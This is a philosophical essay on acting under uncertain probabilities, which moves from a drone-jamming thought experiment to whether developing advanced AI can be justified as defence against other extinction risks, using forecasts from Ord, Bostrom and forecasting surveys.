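The two estimates differ in what John Maynard Keynes called weight, which Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's “Weight of Arguments”* explains as the quantity of relevant evidence behind a conclusion. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it adds weight either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the other. A 50% chance of heads seems right for both, but much more evidence supports it for the first coin.

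If the officer has to decide immediately, and 5% is her best estimate, the two versions seem to justify the same harm. In both, she would kill one person and save five on average. The pilot loses as much in both, and there is no reason to think the hall is less likely to survive in the second version.

Weight matters more when she has time to learn something. Suppose she guessed 5% because she thinks the new jammer is equally likely to be useless or to work one time in ten. Ten failed tests would lower her estimate to about 2.6%, too low to justify killing the pilot. Ten more failures would lower the engineers' figure only from 5% to 4.95%. So if she has an hour to spare, she should test the new jammer before she uses it. Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection can't make up for missing information.

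Weight also matters to a government that is buying jammers for 100 cities. If each city faces one such attack, either model would save five halls on average. The well-tested model would almost certainly save at least one hall, but with the new one there is about a 50% chance that 100 pilots would die and every hall would still be destroyed.

People often say "5%" when they only mean "unlikely", and the true chance may be a hundred times smaller. That is a good reason to lower a guess before acting on it, but it would be a mistake to lower the corrected figure again merely because it began as a guess.

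### Using a range

Sometimes no single probability seems right. Adam Elga imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. An estimate of 40% that the next object will be toothpaste is no easier to defend than an estimate of 15%.

Some philosophers therefore represent a person's belief with a set of probabilities, which they call an imprecise probability. For the coin that has been tossed a hundred times, all the probabilities in the set are about 50%. For the untossed coin, they range from 0% to 100%. A wide range can result from conflicting evidence as well as from a lack of evidence, as when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other.

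Suppose the officer consults several experts, who all have sensible reasons for their estimates, and the estimates run from 0.1% to 30%. She still needs 3%. Should she jam the drone?

### Acting on the midpoint

The midpoint between 0.1% and 30% is about 15%, so on this rule she may jam the drone. The rule always produces an answer, and Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, gives a well-known argument that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. The argument uses bets like these two on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone whose probability of heads is the whole range from 0% to 100% may see no reason to accept either bet and refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a £5 profit.

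Other philosophers replied that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if his argument had worked, it would have shown only that the officer needs some number, which needn't be the midpoint.

The midpoint also depends on how she measures the chance, so her verdict can change even though the jammer hasn't. If her experts instead estimated how many attempts it would take, on average, to stop one drone, their answers would run from about 3 to 1,000. The midpoint would be about 500 attempts, or a 0.2% chance, so she shouldn't jam the drone. If she takes the midpoint by ratio, the chance is about 1.7%, which is still too low.

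It would be better to weight each estimate by its credibility. If the only estimates were 0.1% and 30%, she would need to give the higher one about a tenth of the weight for the average to reach 3%. She can look for evidence about whether it deserves that much, such as how accurate the optimist's earlier forecasts were.

### Acting only if the lowest estimate passes

A more cautious rule would allow the jamming only if the lowest reasonable estimate were at least 3%. The lowest is 0.1%, so she would have to leave the drone alone. The best argument for this rule is that the pilot never agreed to risk his life on the opinion of the most hopeful expert.

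The rule also fits the way many people choose when they don't know the odds. In a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No exact probabilities can justify both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. Both choices make sense if people judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning.

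But the 3% requirement already protects the pilot, since a 1% chance would have been enough without the multiplier. Also using the lowest estimate protects him twice for the same reason.

The rule is even less plausible when the danger is new. If nobody has tried a remedy, some sensible person can usually argue that its chance of working is close to zero. Seamus Bradley notes in his thesis on scientific uncertainty that engineers must design flood defences before they know how often future floods will happen. Likewise, nobody can study past human extinctions to learn what prevents them. If defenders must have firm evidence before they do any harm, they may be unable to act while the danger is still new.

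If the committee's opinions about whether the jammer works at all run from 0% to 100%, even good evidence will never narrow the range. The member who says 0% will still say 0% after a hundred successful tests. The officer can leave out opinions that nobody has good grounds for, but might exclude too much. A range made up of expert forecasts about Kyiv in February 2022 might have left out what happened.

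### Acting if any reasonable estimate passes

The most permissive rule lets her jam the drone because at least one reasonable estimate, 30%, is above 3%. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that when evidence or values conflict, there may be no best option, and more than one ranking of the options may be permissible. If a competent expert has good reasons for saying 30%, it's hard to call the officer unreasonable for agreeing with him. The rule also lets people respond to new dangers.

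However, it makes permission too easy to get. Someone who wants to act can keep consulting experts until one says 3%, and the other experts' estimates can't then take the permission away. Another problem is that Levi's view concerns what a rational person may choose, and it doesn't follow that she may make somebody else die for her choice. A patient may stake her own life on the most hopeful of three competent surgeons, and Wayne may do something similar when he is alone, but the officer would be staking the pilot's life.

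A credibility-weighted average seems the best guide when the harm falls on other people. Under the cautious rule, one pessimist can prevent the officer from acting whatever everyone else thinks, and under the permissive rule, one optimist can allow her to act. An average takes everyone's evidence into account, but she has to choose the weights, so she should be able to explain them to someone with no stake in the decision.

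### The burden of proof

The officer wants to do something that will kill the pilot, so she has to show that it's justified. The pilot doesn't have to prove that the jammer won't work. But having the burden of proof doesn't settle how much proof she needs. A claimant in a civil court usually has the burden of proof too, but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

The burden of uncertainty can shift to whoever is to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence describes a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at an innocent person and shouts "Time to die!" Some theorists think he is liable to defensive harm even though he threatens nobody, because he has culpably created a situation in which someone will get hurt. Even if he isn't liable, he has little ground to complain that his victim didn't wait for proof that the gun was real.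 Similarly, a manufacturer that could have tested its jammer but chose not to shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt just because the product is new.

Another question is who should bear the consequences if the estimate is wrong. In *Reasonable probability of success as a moral criterion* (2011), Harbour argues that decision makers should accept moral responsibility for the consequences of possible failure. McMahan similarly makes the careful driver bear the consequences of her gamble. That seems less fair when someone has to act. A homeowner whose evidence is that the man at her door will murder her child unless she shoots isn't gambling in the usual sense, because she seems to have a duty to shoot. The officer may be in a similar position, so it would be harsh to punish her for an honest mistake. But if she jams the drone, the pilot's family should still get compensation, whether or not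 the hall survives.

### Estimates from people who gain

People who offer a bet often know something that makes it a good bet for them. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think suspicion of such offers can explain the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn. Suspicion is also sensible when the person who says a risky plan will work stands to profit from it.

How much to discount such a claim depends on what the person making it would have said if it were false. Suppose the officer believes that one jammer in ten is good and stops 30% of drones, while the others stop 1%. Before hearing any advice, she should put the chance that hers will work at 3.9%. If an independent tester who judges nine jammers in ten correctly says it's good, her estimate should rise to 15.5%. If a salesman who calls every jammer good says so, it should stay at 3.9%. A more honest salesman, who praises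 all the good jammers but only 60% of the bad ones, should raise it to about 5.5%.

So the right discount varies from claim to claim. A claim that the speaker would have made anyway doesn't support the plan, but it usually isn't evidence against it either, unless he could easily have shown her test results and didn't. The same scrutiny should apply to people who gain if nobody acts, such as an ally who would otherwise have to pay for weapons.

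### Treating benefits and harms alike

The probability of harm may also be a guess. Suppose nobody is sure that jamming the drone would bring down the aircraft, and estimates of the chance run from 1% to 90%. The officer could then get almost any answer she wanted by being strict about the estimates of success and generous about the estimates of harm, or the reverse.

To prevent this, she should apply the same doubt to the harm as to the benefit. The table shows what happens when she doesn't. Jamming is proportionate if the expected number of lives saved is at least three times the expected number of deaths. The last column replaces the light aircraft with an airliner carrying 200 people.

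| Estimates used | Expected lives saved | Three times expected deaths: pilot alone | Three times expected deaths: airliner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest for both | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Highest for both | 30 | 2.7 | 540 |
| Lowest benefit, highest harm | 0.1 | 2.7 | 540 |
| Highest benefit, lowest harm | 30 | 0.03 | 6 |

When only the pilot is at risk, jamming passes whether she uses the lowest estimates for both the benefit and the harm or the highest for both. Someone could forbid it only by dismissing the hopeful estimates as speculation while accepting the most alarming guess about the aircraft. With the airliner, jamming fails either way. Someone could justify it only by accepting the highest estimate of the benefit and insisting that nobody has proved the danger to the passengers.

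Treating both estimates equally can still mean adjusting them by different amounts. If hundreds of tests have shown that the jammer brings down nine light aircraft in ten, there is little doubt about the harm, however uncertain the benefit is. The multiplier already accounts for killing being worse than failing to save, so that difference isn't a reason to also use low estimates of benefits and high estimates of harms. Underestimating the chance of saving the 100 people in the hall would also be careless towards them.

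The benefit and the harm may also depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose nobody knows how strong the jammer's signal is. If it's strong enough to stop the drone and save the hall, it's probably also strong enough to bring down the aircraft. An officer who combines the highest estimate of the benefit with the lowest estimate of the harm is assuming that the signal is both strong and weak.

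## Whether building AI to reduce other risks is defence

A security officer with a jammer can try to save the people in a hall by endangering a pilot. Suppose instead that everyone in the world is both in the hall and on the aircraft. That is roughly how some people see advanced AI, meaning general AI systems well beyond those of late 2026, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Building it might kill everyone, but it might also save everyone from a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their argument has four premises:

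1. Without advanced AI, humanity faces a substantial chance of extinction from pandemics, nuclear war and other causes.
2. Advanced AI would greatly reduce that chance if it worked as intended.
3. The reduction is larger than the chance that building and deploying AI would itself cause extinction.
4. People who can lower the total risk of extinction may expose everyone to whatever risk they add in doing so.

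If all four are true, developers may build advanced AI.

The first premise concerns background risk, the chance of catastrophe from sources other than AI, which continues until something is done to remove it. The third premise compares the fall in background risk with transition risk, the one-off chance that building and deploying advanced AI itself causes catastrophe. As a hypothetical example, suppose the background risk of extinction over the next century is 10%, AI would cut it to 2%, and the transition risk is 5%. Building AI would then lower the total risk from 10% to about 7%.

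The first three premises are factual, and the success condition bears on the second and third, which concern how much AI would add to humanity's chance of survival. The fourth is a moral claim. An action that lowers the expected number of deaths can still need a justification, as turning a trolley from five people towards one does. The premise is easy to overlook because lowering the risk of extinction hardly sounds wrong.

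### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest to stating in full the argument that building AI is a defence against other risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that "sufficiently advanced AI could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival". He expects a superintelligence with the right goals to warn leaders about the consequences of large decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. He also thinks background risk will probably rise as other powerful technologies appear, so refusing to build AI isn't a safe choice.

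Bostrom is replying partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. He answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He is thinking mainly of ageing and disease, which are among the causes of about 170,000 deaths every day. He doesn't draw the argument's conclusion, and says that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

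The argument also comes up in interviews. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, who include many AI researchers and executives. Five speakers argued that advanced AI could neutralise the threats humanity faces from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and concluded that AI is "more likely to help humanity avoid self-destruction than to cause it". Twelve argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity.

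The five speakers' conclusion is a forecast, and it doesn't settle who may take the risk. Truong and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the points where optimists and pessimists about extinction first disagree concern causes and forecasts, and only 11% concern values. Evidence can settle some of those disputes. But two people can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about whether a company may risk it on everyone's behalf.

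Leaders of AI companies have supplied parts of the argument. Bostrom cites *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to support the hope that AI will cure diseases and reverse ageing. Cures for cancer and Alzheimer's would save many lives, but neither disease threatens human extinction. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stresses actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which is a reason to build AI before someone else does.

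Some of the same leaders have acknowledged transition risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei has put the risk of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. This figure includes catastrophes that some people would survive, so it isn't an estimate of extinction risk. The paper also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

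*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) challenges the second premise. Most writing on AI ethics is about how to give AI the right goals, and so assumes that people should build AGI if they can do it safely. The paper argues that general intelligence may be dangerous in itself, and that its value for a species' survival is at best an open question. Human intelligence has produced nuclear weapons as well as vaccines. The paper also appeals to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people shouldn't wait for proof before guarding against very serious harm.

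That is a good reason to doubt that more intelligence automatically makes humanity safer. But precaution can't settle the matter alone, because a pandemic might also cause extinction, and someone could use the same principle to argue for whatever would prevent one.

### Defence without an attacker

The self-defence model requires an attacker who is liable to harm, and a natural pandemic has no such attacker. A virus has no rights, so anyone may kill it, but that does not justify endangering people.

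The people responsible for an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might well be liable to defensive harm. But a catastrophe caused by AI would also kill about eight billion other people. They are like Billy, the bystander whom Victor's grenade will injure, so the harm to them has to satisfy wide proportionality.

A hostile state about to build superintelligence first would fit the self-defence model better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how American politicians and executives have come to talk of a race with China. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If China were about to use superintelligence to subjugate other countries, the people directing the Chinese effort could be liable to defensive harm.

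However, Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They also argue that an American attempt to win such a race could provoke one, start a war, or end with nobody in control of the AI. Even if China's leaders were liable, Chinese schoolchildren and people in Brazil wouldn't be.

The developers may resemble an aggressor more than anyone else here does. On McMahan's view, even the careful driver is liable because she chose to take a small risk. Developers who believe that their product has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe have chosen a far greater one, so they would have little ground for complaint if a government stopped them by law. Necessity rules out anything harsher while laws and courts are available. The developers could reply that the driver's trip protects nobody, whereas they are more like an ambulance driver. That reply depends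 on the factual premises, which would still need to be examined.

### Why the looser standards don't apply

Many people would let Wayne shoot at the gang even though he has almost no chance of surviving. Developers can't claim the same freedom, because nothing that excuses Wayne from needing good odds applies to them. It therefore matters whether AI is likely to reduce other risks.

The appeals to honour, protest and desert apply only when there is a wrongdoer. They don't apply to a virus, which can't treat its victims with contempt or deserve resistance. They can apply to a bioterrorist, but Wayne's right to protest against a gunman didn't allow him to kill the cook next door. Wayne was also alone, so he was risking only his own life. A developer who builds an AI system that might kill everybody is risking other people's lives too, unlike one who tests an untried drug on himself.

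Suárez and Braun both accept lower odds of success when a state fights from necessity. An invaded country knows that the enemy is coming and has to decide within hours, but humanity might get through the century without AI, and it can delay building AI while researchers make it safer. As long as that is true, building it is closer to a war of choice.

### The lesser evil

A lesser-evil justification doesn't require an attacker, so it suits pandemics better than a defensive one does. But the harm prevented has to be much greater than the harm done. Here both harms are the extinction of humanity, so the harm prevented can be greater only if it is more probable.

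The invented figures show how demanding this is. AI would remove eight percentage points of background risk and add five of transition risk. If harm caused counts three times as much as harm prevented, AI would have to remove at least 15 points, which is impossible because the background risk is only 10%. With the same weighting, if AI removed eight points, the highest acceptable transition risk would be about 2.7%.

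A claim to compensation, like the one many people would grant Workman, would also be worthless here, because nobody could compensate anyone after an extinction.

Necessity is another obstacle to treating AI development as defence. One podcast speaker in Truong and colleagues' catalogue argued that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could solve valuable problems without adding dangerous general abilities. If a narrow system could design vaccines nearly as well as advanced AI, the benefit of advanced AI would be only its improvement over the narrow system. Advanced AI should also be compared with better ventilation and stricter laboratory rules.

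Decker argues for developing AGI in the blog post *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says that someone who holds an ethics of rights and duties would find it hard to oppose AGI "without hypocrisy", since developing it doesn't guarantee that anyone will die and "simply raises the possibility". He also thinks that several kinds of utilitarian should favour AGI. Those who care about the number of people should want it because it would help humanity spread across the galaxy, and those who think AI systems have experiences of their own may value it for its own sake.

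The charge of hypocrisy has some force, because almost everyone imposes small risks of death on strangers by driving, and no plausible theory of rights forbids that. But the size of the risk matters. If a car had a 5% chance of killing a pedestrian on every trip, people who drive ordinary cars could object to its use without hypocrisy. The point about the galaxy is weaker still. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all those future people from existing, so the point favours building AI only if AI makes humanity's survival more likely overall.

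A better reply for defenders of AI is that the multiplier doesn't apply. Engineer has to give extra weight to Workman's death because Workman gets nothing from the rescue. With AI, the same people face both the danger from AI and the dangers it would reduce. Suppose the officer's jammer couldn't affect any aircraft but might bring down the ceiling of the hall. She would only have to ask which choice gave the people inside a better chance of surviving, without counting that harm three times.

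### Risky surgery

Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she will probably live for several months, and her daily risk of a fatal heart attack will slowly rise. The operation might kill her at once, but if it works, she will gain many years of better health. She may want to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though her disease could kill her first.

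The comparison with surgery shows why a high risk can be reasonable. Few people would think a surgeon does wrong by offering an operation with a 10% death rate to a patient who will otherwise die soon. Bostrom calculates that, on one set of assumptions about how much longer people would live, superintelligence would raise average life expectancy even if it were very likely to kill everyone.

But the analogy appeals mostly because the disease is fatal. Ageing kills everyone who lives long enough, whereas pandemics and nuclear war may never kill humanity. If the background risk of extinction is 10%, removing it isn't enough by itself to justify building AI that has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom can accept much higher risks because his calculation includes cures for ageing. He also considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and leaves future generations for later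 work. His argument therefore depends mostly on longer lives, and someone who doubts that AI would deliver them can't use it to justify such high risks.

The analogy also assumes that everyone lives or dies together. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his probability of doom could instead stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but they differ morally. A doctor may offer each of 100 patients an operation that has a 5% chance of killing them, but she may not kill five of them for their organs so that the other 95 can live longer. If advanced AI would kill some people and benefit the rest, those killed would be in Workman's position again, and the multiplier would again apply.

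### Whether everyone would agree

An obvious objection to the comparison with surgery is that a surgeon asks for the patient's consent. A patient with heart disease can consider the odds and refuse, and her refusal is final even if the operation would have lengthened her life. Nobody has asked the world's population about advanced AI in a comparable way.

One reply is that everyone would rationally agree if asked. Doctors already reason this way when they operate on unconscious accident victims. They assume that the patient would want to live, and hardly anyone complains afterwards.

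Some people might not agree. Bostrom himself points out that the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, and they may not be able to wait for a safer version. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life but had a 25% chance of killing everyone immediately. The remaining life expectancy of a woman with five years left would rise to almost 19 years, while that of an eight-year-old girl with 75 years left would fall to about 71. Launching AI would help the woman at the girl's expense, and they can't choose separately.

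If AI would add centuries to their lives, as Bostrom thinks it might, both the girl and the woman would gain even at a 25% risk. They might still disagree about timing, since the girl could wait ten years for the risk to fall and the woman couldn't.

Even if the gamble were in everyone's interest, that wouldn't mean everyone had consented to it. Doctors are allowed to guess what an unconscious patient wants because they can't ask her. They aren't allowed to sedate a conscious patient who is still making up her mind, or to operate on one who has refused. Yudkowsky, Soares and others who want a permanent halt have in effect refused. Bostrom rightly says that what people claim to want may not match their interests, because they may be mistaken about the facts or care about their grandchildren more than themselves. But competent patients are allowed to refuse for either reason.

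Defenders of development have a stronger reply. If every risk needed unanimous consent, nobody could build a power station or start a vaccination programme. A ban also needs consent as much as a launch does, because the woman with five years left could complain that nobody asked her before ruling out the only thing that might have saved her.

Part of the answer to her complaint is that failing to save her isn't the same as killing the girl. A hospital that cancels a dangerous operation doesn't kill the patient who wanted it, especially if the surgeon could operate on her only by operating on everybody else in the ward. But this doesn't fully answer her complaint, because many others in the ward may want the operation too. When people who share a risk disagree and can't each choose separately, they need a fair procedure for deciding.

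### Whether a company may decide

The conditions for going to war require a legitimate authority to make the decision, and Uniacke ties the success condition to political authority too. An AI company has no such authority. Its directors answer to its investors and its customers agree to terms of service, but a farmer in Kenya who has never used its products hasn't agreed to anything.

A passer-by who smashes a car window to save overheated children doesn't need authority, because there is no time to find someone who has it. AI companies lack it too, but they have been discussing the risk of catastrophe in public for years, so they have had time to ask a legislature for authority.

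Companies can sometimes rely on public permission instead of having authority of their own. A drug manufacturer may sell a medicine with dangerous side effects once a regulator has approved it. An ambulance driver may speed through a red light because the law permits it, not merely because she expects to save more people than she endangers. A company could likewise build advanced AI with permission from a public body that had reviewed the evidence and had the power to refuse.

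*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It claims only that the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself beyond human control "cannot be prudently ruled out". If states have this obligation, a government that leaves the decision to companies is neglecting it, and the companies can't treat its silence as permission.

One government's approval wouldn't be enough either. The United States can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of Kenya, just as the islanders couldn't vote to poison their neighbours' water. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Going ahead may require at least as broad an agreement, since it endangers people in every country, including those with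 no AI industry.

A critic could say that this view rules out development entirely, because no body represents everyone, and that it counts equally against a worldwide ban. Bostrom fears that enforcing a ban could require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. He also fears that a temporary halt could become permanent. He prefers that the leading developer use its lead over competitors to pause voluntarily, partly because this needs no new regulators.

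These are real dangers, and they count against a badly designed ban. But people generally need less authority to stop someone from endangering others than to endanger them. A party guest may hide a drunk man's car keys, but she may not drive the other guests home drunk because she thinks the trip will do them good. A voluntary pause also lets the company decide when to proceed, even though it stands to profit from proceeding and the people it would endanger haven't agreed to the risk. Bostrom himself lists glory, profit and influence among the reasons some people might have for hurrying.

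Another drawback of leaving the decision to companies is that the least worried one decides for everyone, even if its estimate of the transition risk is the least accurate. Suppose ten companies can build advanced AI, and nine think the risk is too high. If the tenth thinks it's low enough, it will go ahead, and the other nine can't protect anyone by holding back.

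## How much risk from AI the benefit could outweigh

The tenth company goes ahead because it thinks the transition risk is low enough. Whether it is right depends on how much background risk AI would remove. Nobody knows either number, but rough arithmetic limits the possible answers.

### Why the size of the stakes doesn't help

AI developers can't appeal to the size of the good at stake as the laboratory guard could. He was weighing one life against eight billion, but they would be risking the same eight billion lives they hope to save.

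Let V be how bad extinction would be, r the amount by which AI would reduce background risk, and x the transition risk. The expected good is then rV and the expected harm is xV. If harm caused counts k times as much as harm prevented, building AI is proportionate only when

rV ≥ k × xV, or r ≥ kx

V is on both sides, so it cancels, whether it stands for eight billion deaths or also includes trillions of people who would never be born. Counting all future generations makes even a 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk enormously valuable, but it makes adding 0.01 points of transition risk equally bad.

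If k is 1 because the same people face both dangers, AI only has to remove as much risk as it adds. But preventing extinction still can't justify a transition risk above the background risk, even if AI removes that background risk entirely.

The cancellation is only approximate if one extinction would be worse than the other. A woman with 40 years left would lose all of them if AI killed everyone tomorrow, but only ten if a pandemic did so in 30 years. For people alive now, an early catastrophe is worse, which makes the limit on transition risk a little stricter. If most of V comes from future generations, a few decades hardly matter.

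### A ceiling from Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risks of existential catastrophe over roughly the next century. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or in some other way. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists Ord's estimates as 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI.

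Suppose that advanced AI has a 50% chance of halving the risks from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and otherwise leaves them as they are. Together they come to about 3.43%, so the expected reduction is

0.5 × 0.5 × 3.43% ≈ 0.86 percentage points

The highest acceptable transition risk would then be 0.86% if k is 1, and about 0.29% if k is 3. Ord's estimate for AI is nearly twelve times the higher limit. Even if AI were certain to eliminate both dangers, it would reduce risk by only 3.4 percentage points, about a third of the risk he assigns to AI.

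Ord's other causes raise the ceiling further, mainly because he puts the risk from unforeseen dangers of human origin at 1 in 30 and the risk from a further group of human-made dangers at 1 in 50. Climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters add little, since he puts none of them above 1 in 1,000. In total, the risks from everything except AI add up to about 9%.

More than half of that 9% therefore comes from two residual categories. An AI that prevented every pandemic and every nuclear war would not reduce the risk in either one. To get anywhere near 9%, a defender of AI has to claim that it would also protect people from dangers nobody has identified yet. AI might do that, but it might also create some of those dangers.

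### Newer estimates

Ord's figures are one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast such risks. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about the near future. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

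The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.01% from engineered pathogens, 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.38% from AI. The medians among specialists in each field were 1%, 0.55% and 3%. The table applies the same calculation to each set of estimates, and its last column gives each group's estimate of the risk from AI.

| Estimates | Reduction if AI has a 50% chance of halving pandemic and nuclear risk | Reduction if AI certainly removes both | Risk from AI |
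|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ord | 0.86 points | 3.4 points | 10% |
| Tournament experts | 0.39 points | 1.55 points | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.02 points | 0.08 points | 0.38% |

The superforecasters' figures are far lower than Ord's, but in all three rows the risk from AI is larger than the total pandemic and nuclear risk that AI could remove.

The result changes if AI removes every other risk too. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median forecasts of extinction from any cause of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Subtracting the median forecasts for AI gives a rough estimate of the other risks. This is about 3% for the experts, which only equals their estimate for AI, and about 0.6% for the superforecasters, which is more than their estimate for AI. On the superforecasters' numbers, a perfectly protective AI would be worth its risk if k were 1, but not if k were 3.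 Most of that 0.6% again has no named cause.

These comparisons understate the risk from AI in one respect. A forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 allows for the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI by then, whereas transition risk is the risk if somebody does. Superforecasters who replied to a follow-up survey had previously given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When asked to assume that AGI arrived by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Experts' estimates rose from 2% to 6%. The second question didn't specify AI as the cause, so some of the increase may not be transition risk.

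Another difficulty is that the forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The newest comparable forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026. It asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, so the answers aren't estimates of extinction risk. If AI progresses rapidly and can match the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100, and 15% from any cause. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median forecast for AI is 2%.

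These answers can be used to check roughly whether experts expect AI to reduce catastrophic risk from other causes. In the rapid scenario, other causes account for about five percentage points of risk. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about five points for other causes. So faster AI progress seems to add eight points of risk from AI without noticeably reducing the risk from other causes.

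That inference is fragile because it treats medians as if they all came from one person, and because some experts may have classed a pandemic that AI helped to cause as an AI catastrophe. Both scenarios also include some AI, so they don't compare a world with AI to one without it. Still, if the experts shared the belief that advanced AI would greatly reduce other risks, one would expect the remainder to be smaller in the rapid scenario.

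Other recent estimates of the danger from AI are closer to Ord's than to the superforecasters'. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a survey of 1,580 researchers by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the question covers some outcomes in which people survive. The wording may also matter, since three versions of the question in 2023 produced medians of either 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

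Some prominent people give similar figures over a much shorter period. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

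Forecasters disagree so widely that Hinton's second remark is easy to believe. A reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* puts the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI between about 0.0001% and 37%. Forecasters' track records don't yet help much in choosing between these estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

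A fair comparison takes the benefit and the risk from the same people, or averages both over the same group. The estimates vary so widely that anyone who takes each number from a different source can easily get the answer they want. For example, Ord's figures for pandemics and nuclear war give a reduction of 0.86 points, and the superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%. Combining these makes AI seem worth the risk even with a multiplier of 2, but neither Ord nor the superforecasters believe both numbers.

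### When to stop waiting

So far the choice has been between building AI and not building it. But developers could also build it later, when they might know how to make it safer. Waiting lowers the transition risk but leaves everyone exposed to background risk for longer.

Bostrom credits Binder with a very simple model of this choice from 2021. Suppose the background risk of extinction is b a year, and each year of safety research reduces the remaining transition risk by a proportion g. The chance of surviving until year t is e^(−bt). If the transition risk at that point is x, the chance that humanity gets safely through both dangers is

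e^(−bt) × (1 − x)

Waiting a little longer, at a rate per year, reduces the transition risk by gx. It also costs b(1 − x), the chance that something else kills everyone just before an AI launch that would have worked. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

gx = b(1 − x), or x = b / (b + g)

If background risk is 0.1% a year and transition risk falls by 10% a year, developers should launch when transition risk reaches about 1%. If background risk is 1% a year, they should launch at about 9%. The table gives the launch point for other values.

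| Background risk a year | Transition risk falls 10% a year | Transition risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

Ord's estimate of 9% background risk over a century is equivalent to slightly less than 0.1% a year. At that rate, if transition risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait in the model is about 23 years. Humanity's chance of surviving is 90% if developers launch immediately and nearly 97% if they wait.

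Slower safety research justifies a riskier launch because there is less to gain by waiting. If research achieved nothing, then under the model, launching would be the best choice at any risk short of certain extinction. With a constant background risk, humanity will eventually die out without a launch, so even a tiny chance of permanent safety is better than none.

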